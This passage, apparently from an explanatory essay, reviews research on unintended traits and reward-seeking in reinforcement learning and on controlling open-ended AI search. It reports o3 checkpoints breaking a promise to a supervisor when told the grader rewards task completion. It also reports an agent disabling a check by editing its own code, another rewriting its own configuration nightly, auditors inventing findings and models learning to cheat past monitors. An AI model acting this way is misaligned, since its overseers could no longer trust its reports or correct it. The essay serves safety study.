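*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning can change traits that nobody meant to reward. It derives a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a population. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success.

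Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 50 earn a reward. Thirty of the rewarded answers and 20 of the others sound overconfident, so half of all the answers do. The covariance between overconfidence and reward is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05, and dividing it by the average success of 0.50 gives 0.10. If the next round copies only the rewarded answers, the share that sound overconfident rises from 50% to 60%, even if overconfidence played no part in earning the reward.

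The estimates closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured in language models during reinforcement learning. Refusals could decline by the same mechanism if answers that refuse less happen to score better, but this does not establish the cause in the experiments by Shao and colleagues.

### Do models learn to seek reward?

Spreading in this way doesn't make a trait a goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for something more goal-like. They tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

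Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of made-up documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while the company's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, without safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78.

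This is much better evidence of an aim than a falling creature is, because the late version of o3 acted differently when its beliefs about the grader changed, and Sims's creatures had no beliefs about their score. Most of the gap came from better behavior in the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. The other copy's rate of 87% was close to its rate before the extra training, so the documents did not make it more dishonest.

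The test also cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may seek reward in some situations but not others.

The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result. The tendency may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model receives, or on details of OpenAI's training.

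### Would varied tasks make reward-seeking more likely?

Open-ended search varies its tasks by design, which should discourage tricks that work in only one environment. But the same variety may encourage an agent to work out what its grader rewards. *Physics of RL* proposes this based on a simple mathematical model.

In the essay's model, reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards, can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, if training is varied enough. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds. In a single environment, a habit that works only there can be rewarded in every round. If developers divide the rounds evenly among 100 environments, each local habit can be rewarded in only ten, while reward-seeking can succeed in any of the 1,000.

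Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. These measurements could help test arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

The usual remedy for an unintended goal is to add tasks where pursuing that goal earns a low score, such as mazes with doors that aren't red. Højmark and colleagues expect this to work poorly against reward-seeking, because a competent reward-seeker also does well on the new tasks.

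How much this matters for open-ended search depends on the agents. POET's walkers cannot form beliefs about a grader. OMNI-EPIC trains specialists, so each agent encounters only a small part of the variety of tasks. The hypothesis applies most directly to an AI-generating algorithm that trains one capable learner on a long series of machine-made tasks. Even there, it is an extrapolation from a simple mathematical model. The measurements of reward-seeking come from language models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

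### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that open-ended search is harder to control because its designers influence the results indirectly. In ordinary training, the score usually describes the result people want. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions and hopes something useful will emerge, much as a regulator sets the rules of an economy without choosing its products. Tighter constraints on the search may block valuable discoveries as well as dangerous ones.

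Biology gives mixed evidence about whether people can steer such a process. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, the toads failed to solve it and damaged the environment. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, but they suggest experiments on simple systems, such as splitting one search into several copies with different random seeds to see how far the results diverge. If the copies produce very different agents, a safe result from one run is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

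Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that safety, speed and novelty cannot all be maximized at once, so improving two must reduce the third. They do not prove this, and a better automatic check might improve safety without slowing the search. They argue more convincingly that an open-ended system keeps producing things that are harder to predict, so we may learn little about later agents from those that pass a test today. They therefore recommend testing throughout the search and limiting how much can change from one step to the next.

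Hughes and colleagues, who consider open-endedness essential for superhuman AI, also describe solutions to its safety problems as "minimum specifications" for a system worth building.

### Isolation, records and human review

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran its agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, with strict time limits. This protected the rest of the computer, but one agent still disabled a check by changing its own code inside the sandbox. Developers also need to keep the scoring system out of the agents' reach, since GenProg's candidate could delete the correct answers only because it had access to them. A sandbox provides little protection once someone uses the agent outside it.

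People can trace a suspicious result if they have a record of every change. Zhang and colleagues kept such a record, and it was short enough for people to inspect. But a FunSearch run can produce 2 million programs, and one person would need about 17 working years to spend a minute on each. If a search changes a network's parameters instead of readable code, the record is mostly long lists of numbers.

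People may also fail to check the record in time. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that an agent called OpenClaw set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. The user noticed the change in the agent's behavior only two weeks later.

Automatic monitors can screen every program and send suspicious ones to people, but selection can magnify a small error rate. Suppose one in 1,000 of FunSearch's 2 million programs cheats, and a monitor catches 99% of the cheats. It still misses 20. If those 20 score better than legitimate programs, the search will copy them, and their descendants will inherit their tricks. If the monitor also wrongly flags 1% of legitimate programs, people will have about 20,000 false alarms to check.

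### Putting safety in the score

Adding safety to the fitness function can work. The search for agents that fake fewer tool uses produced one that partly solved the problem. But the score then rewards anything that looks safe during testing, as happened when Ofria tried to remove fast-copying organisms.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) ran into this problem while training a language model to find hidden bad behavior in other models. Under their first two scoring rules, it learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included models with nothing to find so that false alarms would lower the score. The resulting auditor was better at finding real problems and rarely raised false alarms. Improving the scoring rule can therefore help a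 great deal, but someone has to notice the flaw in the old rule first.

Penalties carry a similar risk. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that punishing the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

Developers can keep some safety tests out of the score, but these tests remain informative only if developers don't select on the results in some other way. Suppose a search produces an unsafe agent every time, and each agent has a 10% chance of passing the reserved test by luck. A developer who restarts the search after every failure has an 88% chance of getting a pass within 20 runs, and the agent that passes will still be unsafe.
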